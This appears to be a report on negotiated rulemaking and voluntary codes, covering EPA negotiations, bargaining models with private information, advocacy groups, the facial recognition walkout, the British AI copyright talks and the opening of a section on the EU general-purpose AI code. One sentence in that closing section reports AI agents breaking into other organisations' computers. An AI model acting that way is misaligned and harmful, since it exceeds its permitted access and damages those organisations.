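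American fisheries provide a better test of negotiated rules. Boats often catch dolphins, porpoises and whales by accident, and the Marine Mammal Protection Act requires the government to negotiate plans to reduce this. Each negotiating team includes fishermen, environmentalists, scientists and officials. A serious weakness of the EPA evidence was that officials could reserve negotiation for the easy disputes. Fisheries officials have less freedom to do this because the law mandates the programme. Long-term monitoring also lets researchers count the animals caught.

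An earlier study by McDonald and colleagues found measurable reductions in accidental catches and ranked five of the plans by their results. *Comparing stakeholder perceptions with empirical outcomes from negotiated rulemaking policies* (2016) compared that ranking with what team members thought the plans had achieved. Members' perceptions had a statistically significant positive relationship with the measured results, but the two rankings were comparable for only three of the five plans.

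Neither study shows that negotiation works better than conventional rulemaking would have, because the five plans had no comparison group of similar, conventionally regulated fisheries. The studies do show that Coglianese's suspicion of participants' opinions can go too far. People who have spent years on a problem, with regular monitoring data and scientists on the team, can judge reasonably well whether a plan is working. The study still describes their opinions only as a possible reflection of the ecological results, "but not necessarily a predictor of them". An official who relied on the members' opinions would have misjudged how two of the five plans compared with the others, and could have discovered the mistake only by counting the animals.

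## How does private information affect what is agreed and whether it is kept?

Anyone on the marine mammal teams could look up how many dolphins the boats had caught, but in most negotiations over rules, one party knows important facts that the others can't readily check. Economists call this asymmetric information. A company usually knows better than anyone else what a new standard would cost it, and it has a reason to exaggerate. If the others believe it, they may settle for a weaker standard than the company would have accepted. Private information also helps to explain why some companies sign agreements they don't intend to keep.

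### Bargaining under the threat of a rule

Companies often accept voluntary terms because they expect something worse if they refuse. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, built an economic model of this kind of bargain. The basic idea fits in one line. A firm accepts terms that cost it C if

C ≤ p × L

where L is the cost of the rule it would otherwise face and p is the chance that the government imposes that rule. If L is 100 and p is 0.3, refusing costs the firm 30 on average, so it will accept terms costing up to 30.

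Segerson and Miceli found that a single firm and a regulator can always reach some agreement that benefits both. The firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when the threat of legislation is stronger. With several firms, agreement becomes less likely because each may hope the others will do enough to keep the government satisfied.

By the same formula, a firm can come to break an agreement even though its terms haven't changed. If p drops to 0.1 after the firm has signed, breaking the agreement risks an average loss of only 10, so terms costing 30 are no longer worth keeping. Something like this happened in 2017, when American carmakers asked to reopen their emissions standards once they expected a more lenient government.

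At that point, a firm's decision depends on the cost still to come. A firm that had already spent 25 of the 30 would save only 5 by stopping, and would probably finish the job to avoid an expected loss of 10. Agreements that schedule the expensive work early should therefore survive a weakening threat better than those that leave it until later. The vehicle standards got stricter every year, so the carmakers always had the most demanding part ahead of them.

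### Pleading inability

So far the regulator has known what the terms would cost. Suppose instead that it cannot tell whether a firm is able or less able to comply. The regulator can propose a strict text or a weak one. To keep the numbers simple, we assume the threatened rule would cost both kinds of firm the same.

| | Able firm | Less able firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the strict text | 20 | 50 |
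| Cost of the weak text | 8 | 25 |
| Most it would accept (0.3 × 100) | 30 | 30 |

The able firm would accept the strict text if it had to, but it saves 12 by claiming it can't afford to comply. The less able firm makes the same claim truthfully. Since both firms make the claim, the regulator can't use it to tell them apart.

The regulator then has to gamble. Suppose the public gains 60 from the strict text, 35 from the weak one, and 20 on average if the talks fail. Insisting on the strict text yields 60 if the firm is able and 20 if it isn't, while the weak text yields 35 either way. The regulator should insist only if it thinks the firm is more than 37.5 per cent likely to be able. Otherwise it should offer the weak text, even though an able firm will then do less than it could.

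A stronger threat can make the firm's secret irrelevant. If p rose to 0.5, both kinds of firm would accept terms costing up to 50, so the regulator could get the strict text without knowing which kind it faced. But regulators can't raise p at will, because it usually depends on a legislature.

Unanimity makes the problem worse when both kinds of firm sit on the same committee. The less able firm will block any text that costs it more than 30, so the strict text fails even if everyone knows the other firm could meet it. In *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, Manzini and Mariotti (2002) reached a similar result, which they call the "toughest firm principle", where the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. Private information makes this worse because the committee can't tell whether an objector is unable to comply or just unwilling.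 An able firm can also keep quiet and let a struggling competitor object for both.

Real committees include struggling competitors. In the negotiations over wood stoves, several participants told Kerwin and Langbein that the effect on smaller manufacturers had been a major concern. A committee can sometimes avoid the difficulty by giving small firms longer to comply, if it can define "small" by something observable, such as sales.

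A veto can also keep a text from becoming too weak. If an environmental group expected more than 35 from a failure of the talks, it would refuse the weak text, and there might be no agreement. Unanimity therefore weakens the text mainly when those who want strict terms have poor alternatives. Unanimity can also slow the talks. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models negotiators who announce the minimum they will accept before each round and may then be unable to back down. In this model, a unanimity rule can cause wasteful delay even though the negotiators are only dividing a known benefit.

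### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Better bargaining procedures can reduce the harm done by private information, but only up to a limit. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for the simple case of a seller with one object and one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but has only a rough idea of what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not benefit both. Either person can walk away, and no outsider puts in money.

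Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The buyer gains by understating its value and the seller by overstating it, so they miss some sales that would have benefited both. A procedure could reward both for telling the truth, but the rewards needed to secure every worthwhile sale would add up to more than the sales are worth.

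The losses need not be huge. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. This misses about 44 per cent of worthwhile sales but only about 16 per cent of the total gain, because the missed sales are the least valuable.

Negotiations over rules differ from the case Myerson and Satterthwaite analyzed. The government may regulate a company even if it walks away. Others can check some of what the company claims about its costs, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that nobody could check such claims. Governments can also contribute money, as Germany did for its lignite companies, though the prospect of payment gives companies another reason to exaggerate their costs. A committee also bargains over dozens of terms, so private information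 may weaken an agreement more often than it prevents one.

The theorem therefore can't predict how often regulatory talks will fail. Talks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with hidden costs. Kerwin and Langbein, for example, attribute the impasse over injecting hazardous waste underground partly to a dispute over how literally to read the words "no migration" in a statute. Still, the theorem is a good reason to doubt that a skilled facilitator can overcome private information by improving the conversation.

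### Signing without intending to comply

Myerson and Satterthwaite also assumed that people keep their agreements. Almost no voluntary agreements with polluters are legally binding, and *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) shows how much difference this makes.

In Glachant's model, the regulator can ask the legislature for a law, and the firm can lobby to weaken it. Suppose that obeying the weakened law would cost the firm 80 and lobbying for it another 20. The firm would accept voluntary terms costing up to 100 to avoid this, so the two sides can agree on something stricter than the law. Glachant finds that if firms always kept their word, some voluntary agreement would always be better for society than the weakened law, though still short of the ideal.

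If a firm breaks a non-binding agreement, the regulator can only go back to the legislature, and the resulting law arrives later than it would have without the agreement. Firms differ in how much they care about later costs. A patient firm might treat a future cost of 100 as if it were 90 today, and an impatient one as if it were 50. Offered terms costing 85, both sign. The patient firm keeps the agreement, because 85 is less than 90. The impatient firm would have signed any terms, because it never meant to keep them and signed only to postpone the law.

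A regulator that doesn't know how patient the firm is can't tell from the fact that it signed. The regulator can lower the terms to 50, which even an impatient firm would honour, or ask for more and risk the firm cheating.

A legislature that resists lobbying makes such agreements less necessary, because the law would be good anyway, but it also makes firms more likely to keep them, because the punishment for breaking them is harsher. In the simplest version of the model, voluntary agreements improve most on legislation when lobbyists have moderate influence.

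Glachant did not test this theoretical result on real agreements, but it is a reason not to judge consensus processes by the number of agreements signed. Uncertainty about costs can prevent a good agreement, and participants will notice if the talks fail. Uncertainty about a firm's intentions causes harm after the agreement is signed, when participants are already satisfied with it.

### What EPA's negotiators knew

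Kerwin and Langbein interviewed negotiators about the information they had needed during the talks. Only 6 per cent had needed nothing more once the talks were under way. Technical or scientific information was the most common need, making up 33 per cent of those named, while economic information, including costs, made up only 5 per cent. This suggests that hidden costs may be less central than the simple model implies, although technical facts about a plant often determine what a rule will cost its owner.

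When Kerwin and Langbein asked about missing information, about 60 per cent of the answers identified some. The most common explanation was that somebody had the information but had not shared it.

| Why the information was missing | Share of reasons given |
|---|---|
| Some people knew it but didn't share it | 31% |
| It was too expensive to obtain | 23% |
| It was not available | 20% |

These percentages are shares of the reasons people gave, so they don't show that 31 per cent of the negotiators had seen someone withhold information. Some may have been guessing, since a person who lacks a fact can't always tell who has it. The other two reasons in the table account for 43 per cent of the total, and honesty could not have supplied information that nobody had. But the interviews support the worry that negotiators withheld important information.

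Seventy per cent of the mentions from business, and 36 per cent of those from EPA, were of having all the information they needed. No environmental representative reported this. Environmental groups also depended much more on the people they were bargaining with for information. EPA or other parties made up 40 per cent of the sources they named, compared with 23 per cent for big business, and their own resources made up only 13 per cent, compared with 46 per cent. These percentages come from small numbers, 30 mentions by environmental groups and 13 by big businesses, but the differences are large and all in the same direction.

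Differences in money and staff explain part of the gap. Some participants described large organisations that sent "waves" of technical experts and lawyers, rotating them as the subject changed. An organisation with one representative could attend only one working group when several met at the same time. EPA could pay for some people to take part, but of the ten respondents who reported receiving its money, seven were EPA officials, two worked for state or local governments, and one represented an environmental group.

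Participants also said that negotiating had taught them about the technical side of the rule and, even more often, about what the other parties wanted and why. They named other participants as their source nearly four times as often as EPA. About three-quarters thought the information they had was reliable. Nearly 80 per cent of the contested issues were resolved either by a negotiated settlement or by convincing data or analysis. Kerwin and Langbein give only this combined figure, so data may have settled many of the issues or just a few.

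Freeman and Langbein conclude from the same research that negotiation generates more information than conventional rulemaking, and that the poorer groups' disadvantages did not seem to give others undue influence over the results. The first conclusion is convincing, particularly since people are thought to withhold facts in conventional rulemaking too. The second is weaker because it depends on what participants perceived, and a group that never learned how cheaply a company could meet a stricter limit would not know what it had lost.

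Regulators can withhold information too. An EPA official noticed that the industry had overlooked something about compressors but didn't mention it during the talks on equipment leaks. If the official had, the committee might have settled the matter there instead of leaving it to a lawsuit.

### Why companies stay silent, and why some don't

An agency can try to find out for itself what companies know, but this can be slow and fruitless. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to show that tobacco companies were adding nicotine to cigarettes. Its laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times without finding anything useful. The agency learned much more from industry insiders and from the companies' patent applications, in which they boasted about their methods of controlling nicotine.

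Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) use this case in *Seeking Truth for Power* to argue that regulators should look for companies, or people within them, that have a reason to talk. An industry usually benefits if all its members keep quiet, because a company can't take back what it tells the regulator is possible, and the resulting rule applies to everyone. But the silence ends once a company does better by talking. The paper illustrates this with two firms whose payoffs depend on who reveals what they know.

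| | If both firms lose from disclosure | If B can gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |
| Only A reveals | A 8, B 0 | A 8, B 0 |
| Only B reveals | A 0, B 8 | A 0, B 11 |
| Both reveal | A 6, B 6 | A 4, B 6 |

When both firms lose from disclosure, they can be expected to stay silent and get 10 each, although a firm that stops trusting the other may disclose first to protect itself. When firm B can gain from disclosure, it does better by disclosing whatever firm A does. A can work this out, so it discloses too and gets 4 instead of the 0 it would get by staying silent.

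S.C. Johnson, which makes household products, was in B's position in the 1970s. Governments were considering a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in spray cans that damage the ozone layer, and the industry opposed it. S.C. Johnson had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used CFCs in only a small share of its sprays. It announced that it would stop using CFCs, which showed officials that a ban was feasible and may have given it an advantage over its rivals.

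A firm that can comply with a strict rule may support it, rather than claim to be unable to comply, if its competitors are less able. If the rule adds $10 to the firm's cost per item and $20 to its competitors', the firm may come out ahead, unless higher prices drive away too many customers. It may therefore be glad to tell the regulator that the rule is affordable. The regulator should be careful with such help, because the firm has no reason to mention cheaper rules that would hurt its competitors less.

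Companies that share information with regulators also risk retaliation. A former executive at a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after his company cooperated with regulators, other companies bad-mouthed it, withheld support on later legislation and sometimes tried to hold up its construction projects. Coglianese and colleagues argue that regulators therefore often learn more in quiet, informal conversations than in public proceedings, and that complete transparency would deprive them of useful information.

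If they are right, a negotiating committee is a poor place for a company to reveal what it can do. The meetings are open to the public, the company's competitors may be in the room, and a trade association may be speaking for the whole industry. Negotiators do talk outside the meetings, and those Kerwin and Langbein interviewed reported an average of two informal contacts each, most often with members of their own side. Companies might disclose more in private talks with the agency, but environmental groups would then depend even more on what others chose to tell them. An agency could reduce this problem by keeping a company's name and trade secrets confidential while giving the whole committee the general finding, for example that a limit is achievable at a certain cost.

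### Joint fact-finding

In joint fact-finding, the parties agree on the questions, choose experts they all trust and review the results together before negotiating terms. *Effective Representation of Clients in Environmental Dispute Resolution* (Bingham, Esterman and Riti, 2009) advises parties with more power to build trust by sharing data or paying for joint fact-finding. In a lawsuit, by contrast, each side typically discloses as little as it can.

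Joint study works best for facts that nobody yet knows, such as how a pollutant moves through groundwater. It can also help distinguish firms that can comply cheaply from those that can't. If a joint study found that compliance was cheap in plants built after a certain date, the committee could set stricter terms for those plants without asking any firm to disclose its own costs.

Having experts study the facts works less well when one company already holds them, because the experts can study only what the company gives them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how to give companies a reason to share. The treaty required companies to halve their use of CFCs and set up a panel to find ways of doing it. Since the companies had to make the cuts anyway, sharing what they knew could save them money. The new methods they found helped to cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 95 per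 cent. A panel that met before governments had agreed on any cut would probably have learned much less, because anything companies told it would have strengthened the case for a strict cut.

Weaker parties may also struggle to use the results. Several of the EPA negotiators found it hard to absorb all the technical material, and some doubted that the people presenting it were objective. An environmental group may need its own expert just to judge whether the jointly chosen experts asked the right question.

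### Disclosure duties

A legislature can require companies to hand over information before bargaining starts. This reduces the advantage of companies that would otherwise share only favourable results, and it means the committee doesn't have to negotiate for information as well as the terms of the agreement.

But a regulator has to know what to ask for. An agency that has never run a chemical plant or trained a frontier AI model may not know which tests a company has done. Companies rarely volunteer more than the law demands, and a regulator can easily see when a company hasn't replied but will find it hard to tell when a reply is incomplete. American law requires chemical companies to give EPA their studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day. When EPA offered an amnesty to companies that had failed to do so, they produced 11,000 old studies, and nobody knows how many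 more they kept back.

False or partial disclosure can also be worse than silence if officials rely on it. Eli Lilly left out overseas deaths when it applied to sell the drug Oraflex in the United States. Oraflex had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States by the time the company withdrew it.

Coglianese and colleagues recommend that regulators usually look for a cooperative source of information before compelling disclosure, because demanding documents can turn the relationship hostile. They make exceptions when the problem is urgent or the agency mainly wants to confirm something it already knows.

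### Independent inspection

Inspections can show whether a firm is complying, and the prospect of one can also make firms more honest during the negotiation. The able firm in the earlier example pays 20 under the strict text and 8 under the weak one. Suppose any firm asking for the weak text must pay 3 for an independent inspection, plus a penalty of 20 if the inspector finds that it could have met the strict text.

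If inspectors catch half of the firms that pretend to be less able, an able firm that asks for the weak text should expect to pay 8 + 3 + 10 = 21. That is more than 20, so it accepts the strict text. A less able firm pays 25 + 3 = 28, below its limit of 30, so it signs the weak text. Each firm's choice therefore shows whether it is able.

The scheme depends on good inspectors. If they catch only 40 per cent of pretenders, the able firm expects to pay 19 and again claims inability. If they also wrongly penalise one in five honest firms, the less able firm expects to pay 32 and leaves the talks. The margins in a real case might be wider, but an inspector would need enough access and expertise to judge what a company could do, which is harder than measuring its emissions. Inspectors who depend on the companies for future work may also be reluctant to find fault.

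### Review clauses

When nobody knows at the start what the terms will cost to meet, the parties can agree to revisit them after some experience. They can then tighten terms that turn out to be cheap and relax any that are ruinously expensive.

A company that expects a review has a reason to hide how well it is doing. If the able firm starts under the weak text and easily beats it, the review may move it to the strict text and raise its costs from 8 to 20. The firm does better to meet the weak text exactly and complain about the effort. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it makes the evidence at the review misleading because the firm's results reflect what it chose to show.

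The parties can weaken the effect by basing the review on results from the whole industry or from other countries, so that no company's success changes its own terms much. They could also promise not to tighten the terms for several years, so that companies could keep the savings from doing better than expected. But this promise would delay stricter terms even if compliance proved cheap, and companies would respond to it only if they expected the next government to keep it.

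## How do advocacy groups and other non-state participants change the outcome?

Independent inspections and review clauses are more useful when someone outside the company, often an advocacy group, cares about the results. Such a group can change the terms of an agreement, oppose or accept it afterwards, and monitor whether the other parties keep it. The value to the group of taking part in the negotiations depends on how much difference it makes to these things, less the resources it spends on taking part. In practice, a poorly funded group often has less influence over the terms than its formal veto suggests, and few agreements give it the means to monitor compliance.

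### What a seat costs

When Kerwin and Langbein interviewed participants in EPA negotiations, 76 per cent said deciding to take part had been easy. But 42 per cent of environmental respondents had found it difficult, compared with 23 per cent of business respondents. People who hesitated tended to be short of money and staff, or unfamiliar with the procedure or suspicious of it.

Budgets were very unequal. Big businesses reported spending an average of $432,000 on research and information for a negotiation, while state agencies spent $2,260 and environmental groups were also near the bottom. Environmental groups and states spent an average of $700 to $800 on consultants and lawyers, compared with at least $250,000 for big business and EPA. A few very large budgets raised these averages, since most respondents spent little or nothing. The differences are not statistically significant, though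 nearly all are in the same direction.

A poor group can decline an invitation to negotiate a rule, but the other participants may then write the rule without it. If the group also can't afford to sue, it has little choice but to take part. Kerwin and Langbein noticed this fear of being left out in the interviews and concluded that inviting such a group "could be viewed as coercive".

Suppose a conventional rule would be worth 10 to an environmental group, a rule negotiated without the group 4, and a rule negotiated with it 9, minus 2 for the burden of taking part. If the agency proposes a negotiation, the group should join, because 7 is better than 4, but it would have been better off with the conventional rule. This is another reason for caution about the 78 per cent of negotiators who said the benefits of taking part had exceeded the costs. Some may have been comparing taking part with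 being left out of the negotiation, rather than with a conventional rulemaking.

Other organisations wanted a seat badly. Twelve per cent of respondents said they had to press EPA to let them in.

### Who influenced the rules?

Forty-one per cent of environmental respondents and 33 per cent of small business respondents thought they had had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with only 8 per cent of general business respondents and 4 per cent of state officials. Environmental respondents gave the process an average rating of 0.3 on a scale from −5 to +5, while EPA staff gave it 2.9.

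Freeman and Langbein found no sign that the richer groups' advantages gave them undue influence. Participants who thought somebody had too much influence disagreed about who it was. Of their answers, 27 per cent named business, 26 per cent the EPA and 17 per cent environmental groups. Freeman and Langbein also found similar disparities in conventional rulemaking, which the smaller groups disliked just as much.

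The disagreement about who had too much influence is weak evidence of balance. If each side blamed its opponents, the answers would look evenly divided whoever had won. The comparison between the procedures is more persuasive, but its numbers are confusing. Freeman and Langbein say that 48 per cent of negotiators and 44 per cent of conventional participants saw disproportionate influence. Elsewhere in the article, they report that only 27 per cent of negotiators saw it, while another 48 per cent thought some parties had participated more without gaining influence. Negotiation looks a good deal fairer than conventional rulemaking if 27 per cent is the right figure to compare, but about the same if the right figure is 48 per cent.

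Langbein (2002) later reached a less favourable conclusion in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, which again compared negotiated and conventional rulemaking at EPA. She found that negotiation seemed more responsive to the affected parties. She also found that both procedures were unequal, but that the outcomes of negotiated rules "may be more unequal".

These two conclusions can both be right, because having influence over a rule is different from benefiting from it. Suppose a conventional rule is worth 0 to a large company and −1 to a small environmental group, while a negotiated rule is worth 3 to the company and 0 to the group. Both prefer the negotiated rule, and they may both feel that nobody dominated the talks, but the gap between them has grown from 1 to 3. In the EPA interviews, state and local officials rated the negotiated rule's benefit to their own organisation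 at 3 on average, while environmental respondents rated it at 0.1.

Freeman and Langbein also report that people's ratings generally varied less for negotiated rules than for conventional ones. Less variation doesn't necessarily mean greater equality between the groups, because overall variation includes disagreement within each group. If negotiation led companies to agree more with each other, and environmental groups to do the same, overall variation could shrink while the two groups moved further apart. The samples were also small, so a failure to find a difference in fairness doesn't show that there was none. The most reasonable reading is that negotiation doesn't remove the advantage of money and may increase it.

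### After the committee goes home

A group can win something in the talks and lose it afterward. EPA's committees formally stopped work once the agency published the proposed rule, and EPA read a ban in its budget legislation as preventing it from paying for anyone's participation after that. The agency sometimes sent former members the final text informally before publication, but they had to review it at their own expense.

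The poorer groups did much less after the rule was proposed. Seventy per cent of environmental respondents and all small-business respondents reported little or no effort to shape the final rule, compared with 16 per cent of big-business respondents. Every environmental respondent had some contact with someone about the rule during this period, so they had not lost interest. They probably couldn't afford to do more than keep informed.

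These later contacts matter more when the agency has more left to decide. For most of the rules, only a minority of participants thought the contacts had changed anything. But in the reformulated gasoline case, where the committee had agreed only on an outline, 62 per cent of the answers indicated some change. An outline agreement therefore favours whoever has the resources to keep talking to the agency for the next two years.

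### Does access make rules stricter?

A negotiating committee tries to balance the interests, whereas most rights to participate are open to anyone with time to use them. In *Regulatory Democracy Reconsidered*, Woods examined how such rights affected environmental regulation in the American states. Participation might strengthen rules by admitting groups that agencies used to ignore, or weaken them by giving industry formal access. The effect might also depend on which side was stronger, or participation might have no effect.

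Woods measured how strict rules were by what it cost industry to comply. Requiring agencies to give public notice made no significant difference, but giving people direct access to rulemaking was associated with lower costs for industry. For access to the agency writing the rule, this association did not seem to depend on whether environmental or industry groups were more powerful in the state. There was some evidence, however, that politicians who reviewed the rules responded to the groups' strength.

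Lower costs could mean weaker protection, or they could mean that companies had shown the agency a cheaper way to get the same protection. States friendlier to industry may also be more willing to give it access. Even so, the result helps balance Newig and colleagues' finding that participants with real power tended to strengthen environmental protection. Woods studied formal procedures open to anyone, which may have helped companies more because companies could afford to use them more often.

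### Opposition from people who were not there

Giving one advocacy group a seat in a negotiation doesn't commit the others to the result. EPA's negotiation over coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, ended in an agreement. Five organisations, including two industry groups, a union and a national environmental group, wrote jointly to support the proposed rule. Kerwin and Langbein read a random sample of ten comments on the rule, which included this letter. The other nine came from environmental groups or private citizens, and all opposed the rule.

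Ten comments are a small sample, and people with complaints are more likely to write. But negotiators who thought an interest had been missing from their talks most often named environmental groups, usually local ones. A national organisation may accept a trade that reduces pollution across the country but leaves a particular neighbourhood worse off than its residents had hoped. Those residents can still object after the organisation signs, just as excluded irrigation districts sued despite EPA's deal over the Grand Canyon.

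Freeman and Langbein report that negotiated rules drew fewer public comments than conventional ones, so negotiation may reduce opposition overall. Kerwin and Langbein found that critics rarely complained about being left out. Most wanted to change something in the rule itself, and a better choice of members might not have prevented those objections.

### Civil society and peace agreements

The most direct statistical evidence on whether including civil society makes agreements last comes from civil wars. In *Anchoring the Peace*, Nilsson (2012) describes her analysis as the first of its kind. According to a summary by Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, she studied 83 peace agreements between governments and rebel groups, signed in 40 civil wars between 1989 and 2004. She counted civil society as included if the text gave groups such as churches, trade unions or women's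 organisations a role in drafting the agreement or in the peace process that followed. Twenty-eight of the 83 agreements met this test.

In one study, including civil society reduced the risk of peace breaking down by 64 per cent. Peace counted as broken once fighting between the parties killed more than 25 people in a year. A 20 per cent risk of breakdown in a given year, for example, would fall to about 7 per cent.

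Peace agreements that include civil society groups may last longer because those conflicts were easier to settle. Wanis-St. John and Kew (2008) point out in *Civil Society and Peace Negotiations* that these groups rarely get a seat when leaders negotiate an end to a war. Leaders who already trust each other and want peace may be more willing to let them in, and their agreements would have lasted longer even without the groups.

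We can estimate how strong this selection effect would have to be to explain the whole result. Suppose agreements in easy conflicts have a 5 per cent risk of breaking down each year and those in hard conflicts have a 25 per cent risk. If nine in ten of the agreements that included civil society came from easy conflicts, but only three in ten of the others did, the average yearly risk would be 7 per cent with civil society and 19 per cent without it. That difference is almost as large as the one Nilsson found, and it would appear even if including civil society had no effect.

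That would be a very lopsided selection, and Nilsson adjusted for some obvious signs of difficulty, including the country's economic development and the war's length and intensity. She could hardly adjust for how sincerely the leaders wanted peace, so selection probably explains some of the 64 per cent. It would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

It is also hard to attribute lasting peace to civil society in particular, because 22 of the 28 agreements that included it also included political parties. Peace may have lasted because the agreements included a broad range of groups, regardless of which groups they were. *Impact of civil society on peace agreements* (Nilsson, 2026), a review of the research, still discusses disadvantages of inclusion as well as advantages.

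The size of the effect can't carry over to regulation, because advocacy groups have a different role there. In a civil war, churches and women's organisations are usually third parties who can press the combatants to keep their word. In a negotiation over pollution or privacy, the advocacy groups are often one side of the dispute, so inviting them brings the conflict into the negotiation. The reasoning about legitimacy carries over better. An agreement that people outside the leadership have publicly endorsed may be more embarrassing to break, whether the signatories are armies or companies. But Nilsson measured whether fighting resumed, and a regulation can fail much less visibly.

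### The facial recognition walkout

Advocacy groups can also refuse to endorse an agreement by leaving the talks. In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, brought companies and privacy advocates together to write a voluntary code for facial recognition. Sixteen months later, all the privacy advocates who had taken part throughout the talks walked out.

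In their joint statement, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), the advocates said that industry participants would not agree on any concrete situation in which a company should need a person's permission. The advocates could not get agreement even on a proposal they considered a minimum, which was that people should be able to walk down a public street without companies they had never heard of tracking them and identifying them by name.

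Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar at Georgetown University who joined the walkout, told CIO (*Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*) that the trade associations had taken a less protective position than the companies they represented. He said that most leading companies turned facial recognition on only for customers who chose it. This resembles the "toughest firm principle", in which the most reluctant company determines the terms, except that here the associations may have been protecting their members' freedom to change their minds later.

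*Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (Grant, 2015) gives the Consumer Federation of America's explanation that companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might constrain their business. This is more convincing than bad faith because NTIA was not going to write a rule if the talks failed. The federation had also been disappointed by NTIA's previous code, on privacy notices in mobile apps, which it thought could mislead consumers about how widely companies shared their data.

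The walkout did not stop the talks. NTIA said it was disappointed but would continue with anyone willing to take part, according to Government Executive's *Groups Boycott Administration's Facial Recognition Talk* (2015). The meetings ended a year later, in June 2016. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* records that "a group of stakeholders" had reached consensus on best practices. The wording is careful, since the main critics had not joined the agreement.

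NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* offered "general guidelines" and left each company to decide how to follow them, arguing that the technology had too many uses for detailed practices to be feasible. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, told Next TV that it had learned a great deal from 28 months of dialogue (*Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*). In the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016), the groups that had left the talks said the text gave businesses "scant guidance" and individuals no real protection.

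By leaving, the advocates made it hard for anyone to present the code as a compromise between industry and its critics. They may have given up some smaller improvements to it, but 16 months of talks had already failed to produce the agreement they wanted on consent. In U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), they said the one good thing about the document was that it helped make the case for legislation, their preferred alternative.

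### The British copyright talks

The American companies needed nothing from the advocates, so they could finish their code without them. British rights holders and AI developers could not produce a useful agreement without each other, and their talks ended without a code.

The dispute was about whether developers must get permission and pay to train their models on copyrighted work. In 2023 the government's Intellectual Property Office convened a group that included the BBC, the British Library, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Stability AI, and asked it to agree on a voluntary code. Developers who signed could expect rights holders to offer them reasonable licences. In February 2024 the government announced that the group would not be able to agree on an effective code.

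The government had said it might legislate if the talks failed. This looks like the kind of background threat that supporters of negotiation recommend, but such a threat works only on a party that expects to lose from it. In 2022 ministers had proposed letting anyone copy protected works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, then dropped the idea after protests from the creative industries. Developers could hope that a new law would revive the proposal, and rights holders that it would require licences. Neither side had a strong reason to settle for less than it might get from Parliament.

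Developers could also train their models abroad, which made lawsuits a less effective threat. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training in 2025 because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain.

The collapse moved the argument to Parliament. In December 2024 a new government proposed that developers could train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Its consultation drew more than 11,000 responses. Among those who used the online survey, 88 per cent wanted licences to be required in every case and 3 per cent supported the government's preferred option. The creative industries had campaigned hard, so these figures reflect their organising more than public opinion.

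The House of Lords voted repeatedly to make developers disclose which works they had used, and the House of Commons rejected the proposal each time. The law that passed in June 2025 required the government only to publish a report and an economic assessment within nine months. When the government published them in March 2026, it said it no longer had a preferred option.

Rights holders therefore did better by opposing the government's plan in public than they had in the talks, although they still had no licensing law. Developers had avoided a duty to disclose but had not won their exception. Two years after the talks failed, the question they were meant to settle was still open. A negotiated code might have given both sides more certainty, but a vague one like the American document would probably have left them with the same dispute over what it meant.

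### Who watches after the signature?

Advocacy groups could be most useful after an agreement takes effect, because they have a reason to look for violations that the signatories would prefer to ignore. The studies of EPA's negotiations contain little evidence about this, because the researchers asked how the rules were made, and the committees had disbanded before there was anything to monitor.

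Nilsson counted an agreement as inclusive if it gave civil society a part in the later peace process, even if no civil society group had helped to write it. Some of the longer peace she found could therefore come from groups that monitored the agreement or helped to carry it out, rather than from their presence at the talks. In her summary, she recommends that further research separate these roles. If the later role matters more, a government that can't include every group in the talks could still give some of them a formal part in monitoring how the agreement is carried out.

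To hold the parties to an agreement, an advocacy group needs terms specific enough to check. The 2016 facial recognition guidelines let each company decide how to apply them, so it is hard to show that a company has broken them. The group also needs access to information and somewhere to take a complaint. The fisheries teams had independent counts of the animals caught, and the conservationists at the Colorado mine had two nominees on the company's advisory committee.

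Illinois shows how much specific terms and a place to complain can matter. Since 2008, state law has required companies to get written consent before collecting face scans and has let individuals sue companies that don't. Facebook users sued over the company's automatic photo tagging, and in 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement. Those users hadn't taken part in any negotiation, but they could prove a violation and take it to court.

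## How was the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI negotiated, and has it held?

The American facial recognition guidelines were not backed by any law, so a company that ignored them risked very little. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it explains how to comply with a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. The code covers models that can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the drafting, but thirteen experts wrote the text and needed nobody's consent. Most leading Western developers signed it. By December 2026 the code was still in force, and the European Commission was questioning two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers.

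### Thirteen people with the pen

Legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, notes that this left the duties rather vague. Technical standards normally supply the detail in European product law, but they often take three years to write, and the duties applied from 2 August 2025. Article 56 of the Act therefore provided for a code of practice to fill the gap. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code or in some other way.

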